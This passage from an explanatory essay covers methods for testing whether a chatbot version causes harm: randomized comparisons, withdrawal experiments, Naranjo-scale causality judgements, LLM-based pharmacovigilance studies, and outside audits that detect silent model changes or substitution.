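Random assignment doesn't balance reporting if people know which version they have. Suppose A and B do equal harm and each handles 10 million conversations, but the app announces B as new and its users become 50% more likely to report harm. A gets 200 reports and B gets 300. B's count is 4.5 standard deviations above an even split, and with more users this false result would look even more certain.

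Hiding the version's name from users helps, but they may still recognise B by its style. A safer method is to have reviewers who don't know which version was used judge a random sample of conversations from both groups. Random assignment makes the users in the two groups comparable, and sampling conversations means the comparison doesn't depend on user reports.

Some people will switch versions if the app allows it, but the company should still count them in their original group. If a fifth of B's group went back to A, a true ratio of 2 would appear as 1.8. Leaving those people out could be worse, because users who had a bad experience are the most likely to switch.

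The comparison fails if a router sends both groups to the same model. In October 2025, OpenAI began sending ChatGPT conversations that showed signs of acute distress to GPT-5 Instant when the user had chosen automatic selection or another model without extended reasoning. If A and B were two such models, both groups would get GPT-5 Instant in those conversations, and the experiment could not detect any difference in how A and B treat people in distress.

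Randomly assigning users to versions after an alarm exposes some of them to a version that may be dangerous, so it is better to make random assignment part of the release. Anthropic has promised gradual rollouts for changes that could make Claude less capable. But a first group of staff or volunteers wouldn't be a random sample of users, and a small group would produce too few reports to test, as would a fine-tuned version with few users.

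### Withdrawing the version

Withdrawing B protects users and also tests whether B caused the harm. If harm falls where B is withdrawn and stays the same wherever B remains in use, B is very probably the cause.

A fall in reports after a complete withdrawal is weaker evidence. In the first example, a harmless version drew an average of ten reports a week, and 16 reports in one week set off the alarm by chance. The next week has a 95% chance of bringing fewer than 16, whether or not the company withdraws the version. News of the withdrawal may also discourage people from complaining or remind them to complain. And if the company changes the prompt first and the weights a day later, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, a fall in complaints doesn't show which change helped.

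Withdrawing B from a random half of its users for a few days avoids most of these problems, since both halves see the same news. The company should count harms by the date of the conversation, because a seizure can happen a week after the advice. If the harm could be fatal, leaving half of the users on B would be hard to justify, so the company should withdraw B from everyone and rely on replays to find the cause.

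### Judging a single case

Replay can show that B gives more dangerous answers than A, but not that an answer caused a particular injury. Drug-safety staff have long faced the second question. One of their most common tools is the Naranjo scale, ten questions whose points add up to a verdict:

- 0 or less: doubtful
- 1 to 4: possible
- 5 to 8: probable
- 9 or more: definite

The questions include whether the reaction began after the patient took the drug, whether it improved when the patient stopped, whether it returned when the patient took the drug again, whether something else could have caused it, and whether objective evidence confirmed it.

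The scale is meant for drugs, but the case of the woman with epilepsy shows how it works. Her seizure came after the chatbot's advice (2 points), and a doctor confirmed it (1 point). Epilepsy can also cause a seizure in someone who takes every tablet, so the case loses a point on the question about other causes. The total is 2, or "possible". An assessor who was sure that nothing else explained the seizure would give 2 points for that question instead, for a total of 5, or "probable".

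The FDA received over two million reports of suspected drug reactions in 2025, so researchers have tried using language models to judge whether the drug caused the reaction. *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 723 FDA reports that experts had assessed. The model reached the same verdict as the experts in 45.0% of cases, and its total scores had almost no correlation with theirs (0.08). One reason was that the experts gave no points for timing in 99% of cases, because the reports didn't say when treatment began, while the model often inferred the timing and awarded 2 points.

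Agreement rose to 72.0% when the researchers tuned the model's temperature, a setting that controls how much its answers vary. They chose the temperature for each case using a measure of how closely the model matched the experts, which inflates the agreement figure. No single temperature was better overall, and someone assessing a new report wouldn't have the experts' answers to guide the choice.

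*Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026) used four agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 to assess whether a drug caused a reaction. One searched the medical literature, one checked the drug's label, one looked for objective evidence, and one judged the case as a whole. The system agreed with experts on 79.4% of 1,562 drug-reaction pairs from 215 FDA reports. If both had given their verdicts at random in the same proportions, they would have agreed on about 50%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.587.

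Even this result overstates what the models can do alone, because a junior assessor read the agents' reasoning and awarded the points. A junior assessor also wrote the first draft of the expert verdicts. If both were the same person, the two sets of scores weren't independent. A single report supplied 371 of the 1,562 pairs. On five of the ten questions, every pair scored zero in both assessments, so the perfect agreement on those questions isn't informative.

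Raters agreed least on whether something else could have caused the event (kappa 0.269). That question alone decided whether the woman's seizure was "possible" or "probable", and it would be central to most chatbot cases because people often ask for help with a problem they already have. A model could sort the reports and collect the evidence, but a clinician should make this judgement. The clinician would also need to know what the woman would have done without the advice, and neither the transcript nor the Naranjo scale can show that.

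### Who can run the checks?

Only the developer can run every check, because it holds the logs, usage figures and old weights, and can assign users to versions or withdraw a version. It can also argue that handing over its logs would expose people's medical and personal questions, which Anthropic protects even from its own engineers.

But a finding of harm also exposes the developer to lost sales, lawsuits and embarrassment, and the company decides which faults to explain in public and which comparisons to leave out. Even an honest investigator in the company can stop too early, for example after a replay fails to reproduce the fault.

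Outsiders have less reason than the company to protect the product, though a competitor or someone suing the company would benefit from a finding that the version is harmful. But outsiders lack usage figures, and they can't randomly assign users to versions or withdraw a version. They can replay prompts on any version that is still available, and they can sometimes check whether a version has changed.

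Chauvin and colleagues' method checks whether a model has changed by using inputs for which two first words are almost equally likely. To find these, the tester sends random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that get more than one answer. A tiny change in the model can alter how often each word appears, so the tester repeats the inputs later and compares the answers. The team tested 131 services and found suitable inputs for most of them in fewer than 1,500 requests. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest one that needs only the model's output. A positive result shows that something changed, but not what changed or whether it matters. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature or reveal its word probabilities, so outsiders can't run the method on it as designed.

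*API-TAIL* (2026) addresses a different suspicion, that a service secretly sends some requests to a cheaper model. The test measures how unlikely each answer would be coming from the advertised model, adjusts for the service's general settings, and counts the answers that remain very unlikely. With 200 requests, it wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9% of the time. When a tenth of the answers came from another model, it raised an alarm in at least 69% of trials in 13 of 16 settings. In one of the other three, where the other model was an older one from the same family, it never raised an alarm. The test needs the advertised model's weights, so it works only for open models.

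Smaller changes can escape such tests. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), none of three methods reliably detected mildly compressed copies of two of the models. If users complain about such a copy, outsiders may be unable to confirm that the users received a different version.

Organisations that buy access to a model are better placed to trace an alarm because they can log each request, setting and answer. Stella Laurenzo's analysis of Claude Code used this kind of data. But each organisation sees only its own work, and ordinary chatbot users rarely keep more than the conversation.

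Several arrangements could give outsiders more without publishing private conversations. A company could:

- print a code with each answer that identifies the weights, prompt, settings and server, so that a user can copy it into a report
- keep withdrawn versions available to approved investigators for replays
- run an outside team's analysis on its own logs, with the method fixed in advance, and return only the totals
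- let an independent auditor work inside its systems and publish without its approval

The codes would be the cheapest option and would reduce mislabelling, but they supply no usage figures. Running an outside team's analysis protects privacy well, but the team has to trust that the logs are complete. An auditor inside the company could check whether they are, and see which comparisons the company had tried and dropped. If the company chooses and pays the auditor, the audit is again partly exposed to the company's interest in the result.

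The law could also require companies to give researchers access to data. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms to study certain risks to society. A similar right for chatbots could cover report counts, usage and version histories, while transcripts stayed on the company's servers.
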